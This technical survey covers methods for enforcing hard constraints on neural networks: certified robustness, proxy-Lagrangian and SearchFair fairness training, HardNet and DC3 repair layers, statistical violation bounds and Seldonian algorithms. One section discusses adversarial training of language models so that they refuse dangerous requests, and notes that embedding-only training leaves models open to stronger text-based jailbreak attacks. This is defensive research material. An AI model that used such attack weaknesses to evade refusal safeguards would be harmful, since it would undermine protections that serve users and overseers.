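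Some of the reported progress came from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave each of four methods 300 trials per benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP were ahead. At 8/255, all four methods were close, and plain IBP and its relative CROWN-IBP gave the strongest guarantees among networks with high ordinary accuracy. They conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled. They also found that tuning on separate validation images gave worse trade-offs in every case, which indicates that the common practice of tuning on the test set inflates results.

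If an application needs a proof of robustness, the sensible starting point is to train with IBP mixed with an attack, then check the trained network with a separate verifier. If it doesn't, adversarial training keeps more accuracy, but engineers can only tell whether the robustness is real by testing the network against stronger attacks than the one used in training.

### Language models and perturbed embeddings

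In a language model, the corresponding constraint might be that the model refuses a dangerous request however someone words it. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change it by a small fraction. Searching for harmful wordings at every training step takes too much computing time for large models. Many researchers instead attack the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model converts its tokens into. Embeddings are continuous, so gradients can guide the search, as with pixels. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to two methods from 2024, CAT and CAPO.

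This adds a gap that image training doesn't have. Suppose the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 from a given token, and training covers changes of up to 0.1. The box then contains no other real token, and a reworded prompt lies far outside it. Even a perfect worst-case search inside the box would prove nothing about other wordings. Most points in the box also correspond to no text, so training may require robustness to inputs that nobody can type.

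Any protection against real text therefore depends on generalization. This does occur, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites a 2026 theory of why training on changes to embeddings helps against harmful prompts. But *MixAT* (2025) reports that models trained only on continuous changes to embeddings or internal representations remain vulnerable to stronger attacks that use actual text. Its method starts with adversarial text and adds continuous changes, so the training inputs are closer to those an attacker could produce. It takes about as long to train as the purely continuous methods.

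Training on a weaker test can sometimes protect against a stronger one. A 2025 result, also cited in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives theoretical and experimental evidence that training against short added strings protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows as the square of the training length. Both the short and long strings are text, so the result is not evidence that robustness carries over from embeddings to words. Only the refusal rate on real prompts, including kinds of wording absent from training, can measure whether it does.

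## Keeping the real constraint in the training loop

An engineer can often check a hard constraint exactly during training, even if it has no useful derivative. For example, counting how many people a classifier accepts takes one forward pass. The engineer can use that count to adjust how heavily training weights a surrogate, or to choose among classifiers trained with surrogates. If the constraint applies to each output separately, a final layer can also correct the outputs.

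### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest way to train for a constraint is to add a penalty to the loss. Suppose the constraint has the form g(θ) ≤ 0, where θ stands for the network's weights. For a 10% limit on acceptances, g is the acceptance rate minus 0.10. A penalty has a fixed weight w, while a Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight that changes during training:

```
penalty:      minimize  loss(θ) + w · max(0, g(θ))

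Lagrangian:   minimize  loss(θ) + λ · g(θ)     over θ
              λ ← max(0, λ + η·g(θ))           after each step
```

Someone has to find w by trial and error. If it is too small, the constraint hardly affects training, and if it is too large, the network gets worse at its task. The multiplier λ adjusts automatically and keeps growing for as long as the network breaks the constraint. With η = 1, an acceptance rate of 15% raises λ by 0.05 per step, and a rate of 8% lowers it by 0.02.

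Multipliers don't always beat penalties in deep networks. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) trained a network to locate 17 joints of the human body in photographs, with constraints on the joints' relative positions. Each constraint on each image had its own multiplier, and they solved a large system of linear equations at every training step to find the multipliers. This was feasible but slow, and ordinary penalties gave better results. Márquez-Neila and colleagues attribute the failure to constraints from different images that were nearly redundant or slightly contradictory, which made the equations unstable. A limit on a rate needs only one multiplier for the whole dataset, so it largely avoids this problem.

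### A surrogate for the network, the real count for the multiplier

A rate still has zero gradient inside the Lagrangian, so engineers usually replace g with a relaxation g̃ throughout. The multiplier then stops rising as soon as the relaxed constraint holds, even if the network still violates the real one.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, observed that only the update of the network needs a derivative of the constraint. The derivative of λ·g(θ) with respect to λ is g(θ) itself, so updating the multiplier takes only the constraint's value. In simplified form:

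```
θ ← θ − η · gradient of [ loss(θ) + λ·g̃(θ) ]     # relaxation
λ ← max(0, λ + η·g(θ))                           # real count
```

In the earlier example, the scores of 15 out of 100 applicants fell to 0.5, which gave a soft rate of 9.9% and a hard rate of 15%. If the soft rate sets the multiplier, λ falls by 0.001 per step and the downward pressure on the scores eases. Using the hard rate instead raises λ by 0.05 per step, so the scores keep falling until enough of them cross zero.

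The change also helps when the relaxation is too strict. Ten scores of −0.5 contain no violations, but their mean hinge is 0.5. Under a limit of 0.4, an ordinary Lagrangian with the hinge would keep raising λ and reduce accuracy even though the real constraint is already met. Updating λ with the real count lowers it instead.

Cotter and colleagues call g̃ a proxy constraint and require it to be an upper bound on g. The hinge and twice the sigmoid meet this requirement, but a plain sigmoid doesn't.

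### The proxy-Lagrangian

The full method replaces the multipliers with a list of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The task gets the weight λ₀ and each of the m constraints gets its own:

```
L_θ(θ, λ) = λ₀·loss(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ·g̃ᵢ(θ)     # minimize over θ
L_λ(θ, λ) =              Σᵢ λᵢ·gᵢ(θ)      # maximize over λ
```

Since the task adds nothing to L_λ, maximizing L_λ moves weight away from the task while the network breaks a constraint. Once all constraints hold with room to spare, it moves the weight back. The algorithm stores the weights indirectly, in a square matrix M with one row and one column for the task and for each constraint:

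```
set every entry of M to 1/(m + 1)
repeat T times:
    λ ← the weights for which M·λ = λ
    v ← (0, g₁(θ), ..., g_m(θ))               # real constraints
    save θ and λ
    θ ← θ − η_θ · gradient of L_θ             # proxy constraints
    multiply each entry M[i, j] by exp(η_λ · vᵢ · λⱼ)
    rescale each column of M to add up to 1
```

With one constraint, both weights start at 0.5. If g = 0.05 and η_λ = 2, the first update raises the constraint's weight to 0.5125 and lowers the task's to 0.4875. In practice, the algorithm estimates the constraints and gradients from small batches.

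The matrix makes a stronger guarantee possible than a single list of weights would. Over a long run, no fixed rule of the form "move the task's weight to constraint i" would have raised the average of L_λ by more than a small amount ε. Such a rule adds λ₀·gᵢ(θ) at each step, so the average of λ₀·gᵢ(θ) is at most ε. Dividing by the average of λ₀ gives the main result of Cotter and colleagues:

```
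average of gᵢ over the saved networks, weighted by λ₀   ≤   ε / (average λ₀)
```

The bound on ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

### A guarantee for a random mixture

The weighted average in this theorem describes a system that picks a saved network at random for each decision, with probability proportional to its λ₀. The constraint holds approximately for this mixture but not necessarily for any single network in it, including the last one saved.

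A single suitable network may not exist. Suppose training can reach only network A, which accepts 15% of applicants and has a low loss, or network B, which accepts 5% and has a higher loss. While λ is low, training produces A. A breaks the 10% limit, so λ rises until training produces B. Then λ falls and the cycle repeats. Using each network for half the decisions accepts 10% of applicants on average.

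A mixture of hundreds of networks would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues prove that m + 1 networks are enough for m constraints, and find them by solving a linear program over the saved networks with the real constraint values. Even a small mixture can give two identical applicants different answers, which many organizations would not accept. Averaging the networks or combining their outputs by vote makes the decisions consistent, but the theorem doesn't cover the combined classifier.

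The bound is useful only if the average λ₀ isn't tiny. To ensure this, Cotter and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights meets every proxy constraint with a margin. They also assume either that the loss and the proxies are convex in the network's weights, or that a procedure can find a nearly optimal network for any λ. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and gradient descent is not such a procedure. If a deep network never meets the constraint, λ₀ can fall towards zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

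The theorem also compares the mixture's loss only with that of the best network that satisfies the proxy constraints, so it doesn't guarantee a lower loss than using the proxies for both updates. The evidence that the method finds more accurate classifiers is experimental.

### A 95% target on census data

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income data. The classifier had to identify people who earn more than $50,000, and its rate of correctly identifying them among women, men, Black people and white people each had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They trained linear models for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 50 steps. "Hinge only" means that they also used the hinge to set the multipliers. The last two columns give each group's rate on test data as a share of the overall rate.

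| Method | Models in mixture | Test error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge only | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Hinge only, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The hinge-only mixture overshot the target by 31 points for Black people, and its error rate was 2.1 points higher than the unconstrained model's. The proxy version came within a point of the target for both groups with almost no loss of accuracy.

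The proxy version still missed the target slightly, for two reasons. The mixture of 100 models was already short on the training data, at 94.7% for women and 94.5% for Black people, because a finite run satisfies the constraints only approximately. The reduced mixture reached 95.0% for both groups in training but fell short on test data, because a classifier that only just meets a limit in training can easily miss it with new people. The hinge-only models avoided this problem because they overshot the target by a wide margin. Aiming for 96% or 97% in training would give the proxy version a margin too, and would probably add less error than the hinge did.

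Linear models with a hinge loss are a favourable case because they satisfy the convexity assumption. The method was also reliable in Lohaus and colleagues' comparison on six datasets.

### Searching with the real measure

SearchFair, the method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, uses the relaxation to produce candidates and the real fairness measure to choose among them. It trains a classifier by minimizing

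```
loss(f) + λ · relaxed DDP(f) + β · regularization(f)
```

where DDP is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. The relaxed difference has a sign, so raising λ keeps pushing in the same direction and eventually favours the other group. Suppose that λ = 0 gives a real DDP of 0.20 and λ = 1 gives −0.10. SearchFair tries λ = 0.5 and measures the real DDP. If this is still positive, the next attempt is 0.75, and if it is negative, 0.25. Ten halvings leave an interval about 0.001 wide, and the method returns the fairer of the classifiers at its two ends.

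The search works because the real DDP changes continuously with λ, so it must pass through zero between a positive and a negative value. Lohaus and colleagues prove this under several conditions, most importantly that the training problem is strongly convex. Each λ then has exactly one best classifier, which changes gradually with λ. For linear and kernel models, adding a squared penalty on the weights is enough to make the problem strongly convex. A deep network has many local minima, so two nearly equal values of λ could produce very different networks, and the DDP could jump over zero.

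The relaxation can be inaccurate, as long as the real DDP changes sign somewhere in the range of λ. Lohaus and colleagues tested SearchFair with the same kind of hinge bounds that had proved impossible to satisfy as constraints. It always brought the real difference on test data very close to zero, and only the method of Cotter and colleagues matched it.

Enforcing fairness can still greatly reduce accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair and the proxy-Lagrangian reached a DDP near zero the same way the linear relaxation did, by giving almost everyone the same answer. The 95% target had barely reduced accuracy on the same dataset because it compares only people with high incomes, whereas a DDP near zero requires equal acceptance rates across groups regardless of income.

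Binary search also handles only one constraint at a time. If a classifier has to satisfy separate limits for four groups, multipliers are more practical.

### Building the constraint into the output

Neither multipliers nor a search can prevent a violation on a new input. If the constraint applies to each output separately, such as a speed limit for a robot, a final layer can prevent violations by changing any forbidden output to a permitted one. This doesn't work for a constraint on an acceptance rate, because the rate depends on many decisions and no single one violates it.

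Suppose a network has two outputs and the first must be at least as large as the second. If it produces (3, 5), the excess is 2, and moving each output by 1 gives (4, 4), the nearest permitted point. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this correction to several linear constraints at once:

```
constraints:   l ≤ A·y ≤ u          # A, l and u may depend on the input
corrected:     y′ = y + A⁺·[ max(0, l − A·y) − max(0, A·y − u) ]
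               A⁺ = Aᵀ·(A·Aᵀ)⁻¹
```

The formula adjusts the output so that every violated constraint sits exactly at its limit and the value of every other constraint stays the same, so one step satisfies them all. With several constraints, the result isn't always the nearest permitted point. The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so the network can train with it in place.

The guarantee requires that some permitted output exists for every input and that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. A therefore can't have more rows than there are outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit. The layer can confine two outputs to a parallelogram, for example, but not to a triangle, which needs three rows. Min and Azizan also prove that networks with the layer can approximate any function that obeys the constraints, provided ordinary networks can approximate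 it.

### Completion and correction

The earlier *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) also covers nonlinear constraints and treats equations and inequalities differently. The network produces only some of the outputs, and a solver computes the rest from the equations. Gradient steps then reduce any violation of the inequalities while the equations continue to hold.

For example, suppose two outputs must add up to 10 and the second must be at least 4. If the network gives 7 for the first, completion gives 3 for the second, which is 1 too low. The squared violation is (y₁ − 6)², where y₁ is the first output. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the pair to 6.8 and 3.2, and each further step removes a fifth of the remaining violation. After ten steps, the number that Donti and colleagues used in most experiments, the second output is still about 0.11 too low. The outputs add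 up to exactly 10 throughout, but the second reaches 4 only in the limit.

Min and Azizan compared the methods on optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The networks predicted the solution directly. The table shows the average number of broken constraints per problem and the value the networks were trained to minimize.

| Method | Inequalities broken | Equations broken | Objective |
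|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12 | 50 | −27.43 |
| Penalty | 0 | 50 | −13.13 |
| DC3 | 0 | 0 | −12.57 |
| HardNet | 0 | 0 | −14.10 |
| Conventional solver | 0 | 0 | −14.28 |

The plain network had the lowest objective only because it ignored the constraints. A penalty rarely reduces an equation's error to exactly zero, so the penalty network broke all 50 equations, though by only 0.1 on average. HardNet came close to the solver's objective and took about 7 milliseconds on the test set, while the solver took 1,182.

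DC3 did worse on other tasks. When Min and Azizan trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, DC3's worst violation of the safety limits, added up along the route, was 6.86, almost the same as the penalty network's 6.92. The limits require more than avoiding collisions, and both methods' routes seemed to avoid the obstacles despite the violations. HardNet had no violations, but its routes were about 8% higher on the measure the controllers were trained to minimize.

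Another experiment tested networks partly outside the range of their training inputs. The penalty network's worst violation was 3.70, compared with 3.16 for a network trained without a penalty. A penalty applies only to training inputs, while HardNet's layer also enforces the constraint on inputs unlike any in training.

### Nonlinear constraints

One linear correction isn't enough for a curved constraint. *HardNet++*, by Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), approximates the constraints by straight lines around the current output, takes a corrective step and repeats:

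```
y ← y − Jᵀ·(J·Jᵀ + ε·I)⁻¹·r(y)
```

Here r(y) lists the amounts by which the output breaks each constraint, and J contains the constraints' derivatives. If the constraint is y² ≤ 4 and the network outputs 3, the undamped steps (ε = 0) lead to 2.17, 2.006 and 2.00001. The violation shrinks with each step but never reaches zero. The damping term ε shortens the steps. It also allows movements that slightly change a constraint that already holds, which a strict HardNet step would forbid. On curved constraints, such movements can be the only way to reach a permitted point.

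Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if the constraints are smooth enough, the damping is strong enough, and the gradient of the violation stays nonzero until the violation reaches zero. The last condition fails, for example, when a route must stay outside an ellipse and the network places a point exactly at the centre. The gradient there is zero, so the correction doesn't move the point.

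They tested the method on a vehicle that plans ten steps ahead, with 30 equations of motion and 50 inequalities, and allowed 500 corrective steps per output. The table gives the largest constraint violation over 100 starting positions.

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Speed and turning limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Distance from the obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
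| Average extra cost over a solver | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |

DC3 satisfies the equations of motion exactly because it solves for the positions, but HardNet++ kept closer to the other limits and found much better routes. None of the three methods satisfied every constraint exactly, so a count that allows no tolerance could record a failure where the table shows a violation of 0.006. An engineer who uses such a layer has to decide what tolerance is safe, or train with slightly tighter limits.

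### Correcting the distribution

The nearest permitted output may not be the most likely one. Suppose a generative model predicts charges of +1.0 and −0.4 for two parts of a molecule whose total charge must be zero, with variances of 0.1 and 0.5. The total is 0.6 too high. Projection subtracts 0.3 from each, giving +0.7 and −0.7. But the first charge has a much smaller variance, so it makes more sense to subtract 0.1 from the first and 0.5 from the second, giving +0.9 and −0.9.

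Li, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Deep Generative Models under Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, keep the real constraint in the training loop by conditioning the model's distribution on it before drawing a sample. For a Gaussian distribution, an exact formula gives the new mean and variance, so every sample satisfies the equations. In a test with a variational autoencoder, a common type of generative model, the unconstrained version reached a log-likelihood of −22.4 (higher is better) but violated the constraint by 0.30 on average. Correcting the samples with a constraint layer removed the violations but lowered the log-likelihood to −34.5. Conditioning also removed the violations, and it raised the log-likelihood to −21.5. The method handles only linear equations, so it can't enforce a speed limit or a distance from an obstacle.

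### When the repair does the work

A repair layer can create a new flat region in the training loss. The layer that turns (3, 5) into (4, 4) also turns (2, 6) into (4, 4). A loss that depends only on the repaired output has the same value for both inputs, so it gives the network no gradient towards the permitted region.

Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) argue in *Only Project Once* that current methods let the network leave most of the constraint to the repair steps. Methods such as DC3 run several repair steps during training, pass gradients back through them and penalize only the violation that remains. If the repair succeeds, the penalty is zero and does not push the raw output toward satisfying the constraint. If the repair fails, the fixed penalty may be too weak relative to the task loss.

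Their remedy uses a single repair step in training and treats the repaired output as a constant in the backward pass. With y for the raw output and y′ for the output after one step:

```
loss = task(y) + Σₖ wₖ·violationₖ(y) + w_d·‖y′ − y‖
wₖ ← max(0, wₖ + γ·min( log₁₀( violationₖ(y′) / τ ), D ))
```

The weights work much like Lagrange multipliers, except that they are adjusted according to the violation left after one repair step. At the default settings (γ = 0.01, τ = 0.0001, D = 1), a remaining violation of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.01, and a remaining violation of 0.00001 lowers it by the same amount. The weight therefore stays low for a constraint that one step can fix and keeps rising for one that is hard to repair. The weight w_d follows a similar rule based on how far the repair moves the output. When the trained network is used, its output still goes through up to ten repair steps.

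When Aebersold and colleagues switched off both kinds of penalty on six artificial problems, the average violation in the raw outputs rose from 0.06 to 1.19. The repair still produced permitted outputs about 99% of the time, so checking only whether the final outputs were permitted would hardly have revealed the change. But the solutions became much worse, with the largest average gap to the best possible objective rising from 0.08 to 0.93.

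Donti and colleagues had found similar evidence in an earlier experiment. When they removed DC3's penalty for remaining violations, the largest violation on a set of quadratic problems averaged 23.83 despite the correction steps. The network's outputs had moved too far from satisfying the constraints for ten correction steps to bring them back.

Leaving the repair out of training altogether can also fail. On the same problems, DC3 trained without correction reached an objective of only −1.39, compared with −13.46 for the full method and −15.05 for a solver. In a task of running a power network at the lowest cost, omitting correction from training made no difference to the objective. The single step used by Aebersold and colleagues is a compromise, since the network adapts to the repair without needing gradients through the repair.

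On a larger version of the power-network task, their method trained in under four hours, compared with almost ten for DC3, and its largest violation was 0.0015 instead of 0.0053. They also tested an artificial constraint whose boundary they could make increasingly wavy. At one high level of waviness, 100% of their method's outputs satisfied the constraint, compared with 52% to 96% for four methods that train through many repair steps. When the threshold τ was set so high that the constraint weights barely grew, their method's share fell to 79%. The method complied better than DC3 but its solutions were further from optimal, with an average gap to the best objective of 2.7, compared with 1.5 for DC3.

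All these tests involve predicting solutions to optimization problems, so they don't show how the method would work for a network that has to fit data. The risk of relying on a repair also depends on which kind the finished system uses. HardNet's correction always succeeds when its conditions hold, so a network that relies on it still satisfies the constraint. Reliance becomes dangerous when the repair can stop too early or when someone later uses the raw outputs without it. Logging the violation before and after the repair shows how much the network relies on it.

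### Matching the method to the constraint

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the engineer can evaluate the constraint during training, differentiate it, and project an output onto the permitted set. When several methods fit, the one with the strongest guarantee is usually the best starting point.

| Constraint | Evaluate? | Differentiate? | Project? | Method | What holds afterwards |
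|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on acceptance rates | Yes | No | No | Proxy-Lagrangian | Near-compliance on average for a random mixture, in convex problems |
| Gap between two groups' rates, with a linear or kernel model | Yes | No | No | SearchFair | A gap near zero on the training data |
| Limit on a smooth average over the data | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary Lagrangian | No guarantee for deep networks |
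| Linear limits on each output, with no more rows than outputs | Yes | Yes | In one step | HardNet | Exact compliance on every input |
| Linear equations for a Gaussian generative model | Yes | Yes | In one step | Conditioning the distribution | Exact compliance for every sample |
| Equations that determine some outputs from the others, plus inequalities | Yes | Yes | By repeated steps | DC3 | Equations hold if the solver succeeds, inequalities approximately |
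| Other smooth nonlinear limits on each output | Yes | Yes | By repeated steps | HardNet++, or one repair step with adaptive penalties | Small violations if the repair converges |
| Correct class under every small change to an image | Too slow in training | No | No | Attacks or provable bounds | Only what a separate verifier proves |

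## Testing whether the constraint holds

Most of the methods above guarantee little about how a deep network will behave on new inputs, so an engineer has to test the finished network. The first step is to count how many times it violates the constraint. The other checks help explain that count or predict whether it will change.

### From the count to its cause

The count should come from running the network exactly as it will be deployed, with rounded weights, converted gates and the real cut-off, on held-out inputs. It is still only an estimate. A classifier that accepts 98 of 1,000 held-out applicants meets a 10% limit on that sample, but its acceptance rate among all applicants could easily be 11%.

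The next step is to plot the true violation and the surrogate violation at every checkpoint. Together, the two curves narrow down the cause of a failure:

| Surrogate violation | True violation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Training works as intended |
| Falls | Stays high | The surrogate is too lenient, and training exploits it |
| Stays high | Falls | The surrogate is too strict and may reduce accuracy |
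| Stays high | Stays high | The constraint has too little weight, the gradient is poor, or no network of this kind can comply |

An STE has no surrogate value to plot, so the engineer has only the true curve.

A network may also meet a limit for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Retraining a classifier with acceptance-rate limits of 5%, 10% and 20% can reveal this. If it accepts 8% of applicants without any constraint, only the 5% limit should change its acceptance rate. If it accepts 15% under all three limits, the surrogate isn't controlling the rate. The complex classifiers on the Adult data failed this check.

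The engineer should then check a histogram of the scores to see whether many fall close to the threshold. If a classifier accepts 9.5% of applicants and another 2% score just below the threshold, a small change in the inputs could raise the acceptance rate to 11.5%.

Retraining with a different surrogate shows whether the result depends on the surrogate's shape. Khatti and colleagues often got better results with a "smoothed step", a straight ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners, than with the sigmoid. If both functions multiply their input by 10, an output 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.73 of a positive decision with the sigmoid and almost 1 with the smoothed step. Two surrogates with the same weakness can give the same wrong answer, so replacing a lenient surrogate with a strict one, such as the hinge, is more informative.

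If the system has a repair layer, the engineer should count violations before repair, after one repair step and after all the steps. A high count before repair is harmless only if the repair always runs and always succeeds. The quality of the repaired outputs matters too. Aebersold and colleagues trained networks on six artificial problems without repair and added it only at test time. Nearly all the final outputs satisfied the constraints, but the solutions were very poor.

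### Harder inputs

A network that passes all these checks can still fail on inputs unlike the held-out data. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) describes an income classifier trained on 2014 US state data that becomes less fair and less accurate on 2018 data. Engineers can simulate such changes by holding out the most recent year, a whole region or one type of camera.

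Testers who know how the mix of inputs will change can also reweight the test results. Suppose night-time photographs make up 5% of the test but will make up 20% of real use. Each violation at night then counts four times, and each violation by day counts 0.84 times. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into a test for AI agents. The correction requires a known and limited ratio between each input's frequency in real use and its frequency in the test, so it can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the test.

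If a constraint must hold for every input, the engineer also needs a stronger search for violations than the one used in training. It could take more steps, start from several random points or avoid gradients. Multi-step attacks exposed the collapsed image classifiers that one-step attacks had missed. Finding a violation proves that the constraint doesn't hold for every input, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter such inputs. If the search finds no violations, it may have been too weak to find them.

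### What a clean test shows

Suppose a network breaks a constraint in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent trials contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean test is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n        # because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
```

After 3,000 clean trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. One violation in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

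No other calculation can give a stronger guarantee from the same clean sample without further assumptions. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) derives the same expression, with δ in place of 0.05, by comparing a safe and an unsafe distribution that can produce identical clean samples. A rule that passed networks on weaker evidence would pass unsafe ones too often.

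The bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Ten frames from one video are not ten independent trials. The bound also applies to the mix as a whole, not to each kind of input separately. If only 150 of the 3,000 photographs show night scenes, a test with no violations still allows a violation rate of 2% at night.

Choosing among checkpoints also invalidates the bound. A checkpoint with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a violation. If an engineer tests 20 such checkpoints on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The engineer can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint on new data, or by dividing the 5% by 20, which roughly doubles the bound to 6/n.

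Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues solve it with an imaginary gambler, who bets that the violation rate is below some level u. In simplified form:

```
wealth = 1
after each trial:   wealth ← wealth · (1 + λ·(u − x))     # x = 1 for a violation, else 0
certify when wealth reaches 20
```

If the true rate is u or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the engineer checks the results. With u = 0.1% and a bet size λ of 1, each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1.001, so certification again takes about 3,000 clean trials. But one violation would remove 99.9% of the wealth, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

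The full method bounds the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, because developers can fix or plan for the known kinds. In a test on records of real coding agents, with 538 categories of failure, bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, all with reliable labels. Using an automatic labeller with occasional checks reduced the reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

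### Optimization finds the surrogate's mistakes

Testing a surrogate on random inputs can give a misleadingly good result, because an optimizer doesn't choose inputs at random. It looks for the best option that the surrogate accepts, and this is often one that the surrogate wrongly accepts. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, illustrate this with decisions that consist of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1:

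```
true constraint:      u + v ≤ 1
surrogate:            v ≤ 1           # too lenient by u
surrogate + margin:   v ≤ 0.1         # margin of 0.9
```

The margin of 0.9 covers the surrogate's error at 90% of random points. Only 5% of the random points that the surrogate accepts with this margin break the true constraint. But if users want v to be as large as possible and also prefer a large u, the optimizer always returns u = 1 and v = 0.1. These add up to 1.1, which the true constraint forbids, so the violation rate is 100%. The rate drops to 0% if users prefer a small u instead, because the optimizer then returns u = 0 and v = 0.1. Thind and colleagues prove that in this setting the violation rate can take any value from 0% to 100%, whatever share of random points the margin covers.

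Training a neural network is a similar search, over weights instead of decisions. A surrogate that closely matches the true constraint when measured before training may therefore no longer match it afterward.

Thind and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. They set a margin with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to cover a chosen share of a model's errors on random inputs, in this case 90%. The margin covered 89% to 94% of random inputs but barely changed the share of returned decisions that broke the constraint:

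| Simulation | Violations without margin | Violations with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In a further study of the reactor and the plant, coverage at the returned decisions fell as low as 17% in one run. Points near the boundary might be harder to predict, so Thind and colleagues also tested random points equally close to it. In almost every run, the margin's coverage was higher at these random points than at the returned decisions, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Pulling the optimizer away from the boundary restored full coverage in 28 of 30 runs. Both results suggest that the optimizer's choices are the main cause of the low coverage.

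### Calibrating on returned decisions

Their remedy, selected-risk calibration, tests the decisions that the optimizer actually returns. It draws a set of realistic objectives, such as different combinations of prices, solves each one with the surrogate and checks the results against the true constraint. The engineer first uses separate sets of objectives to tune several candidate margins to the same cost and pick the one with the fewest violations. After fixing that margin, the engineer solves n new objectives, counts the violations and computes an upper bound on the violation rate. This bound is like the 3/n bound but allows for some violations.

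The target violation rate was 12%, and a margin passed if it had at most 19 violations (6.3%) on 300 new objectives. This strict threshold kept the chance of wrongly passing any of the study's 40 margins below 5%. Thind and colleagues checked 30 of the margins on further objectives. Violation rates were at most 5% for the 22 that had passed and 13% to 20% for the eight that had failed.

They also used errors at returned decisions to design a better margin. At equal cost, it had no more violations than rival methods in 57 of 62 comparisons, although several simpler margins did better on the water network at the highest cost.

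The certificate covers only the solver and the distribution of objectives used in the test. Choosing and testing one margin at one cost level also takes 1,800 evaluations of the true constraint. A 12% violation rate would be far too high for many uses. Certifying a rate of 0.1% would take at least 3,000 objectives with no violations for a single margin, or about 6,700 for each of 40 margins.

### A safety test that can reject the network

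High-confidence constrained learning makes a held-out test part of the training algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when a network breaks the constraint, and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm a, trained on a dataset D, must satisfy

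```
Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 )  ≥  1 − δ
```

The randomness here comes from the dataset. If δ is 5% and somebody collected many complete datasets and trained a network on each, at most about 5% of the networks would break the constraint. This share is different from a single network's true violation rate, though g can include a limit on that rate.

Their regression algorithm works in four steps:

```
1. Split the data: 20% for training, 80% for the safety test.
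2. Train the most accurate candidate that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test data to compute an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".
```

The guarantee comes from the test, so any surrogate can produce the candidate. A bad surrogate only makes "No Solution Found" more likely.

Suppose 8,000 applicants are available to test the 10% acceptance limit, and δ is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded values, adds 1.4 percentage points to the observed rate, so the classifier passes only if it accepts at most 8.6% of them. Student's t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve and adds only about half a point, so a classifier that accepts 9.4% passes. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on such an approximation.

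On records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods overestimated men's university grades and underestimated women's, while quasi-Seldonian regression kept the difference between the two average errors within the chosen limit of 0.05. In a classification task with the same data, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions of fairness. In 200 trials with simulated diabetes patients, an algorithm from the same family never chose an insulin policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

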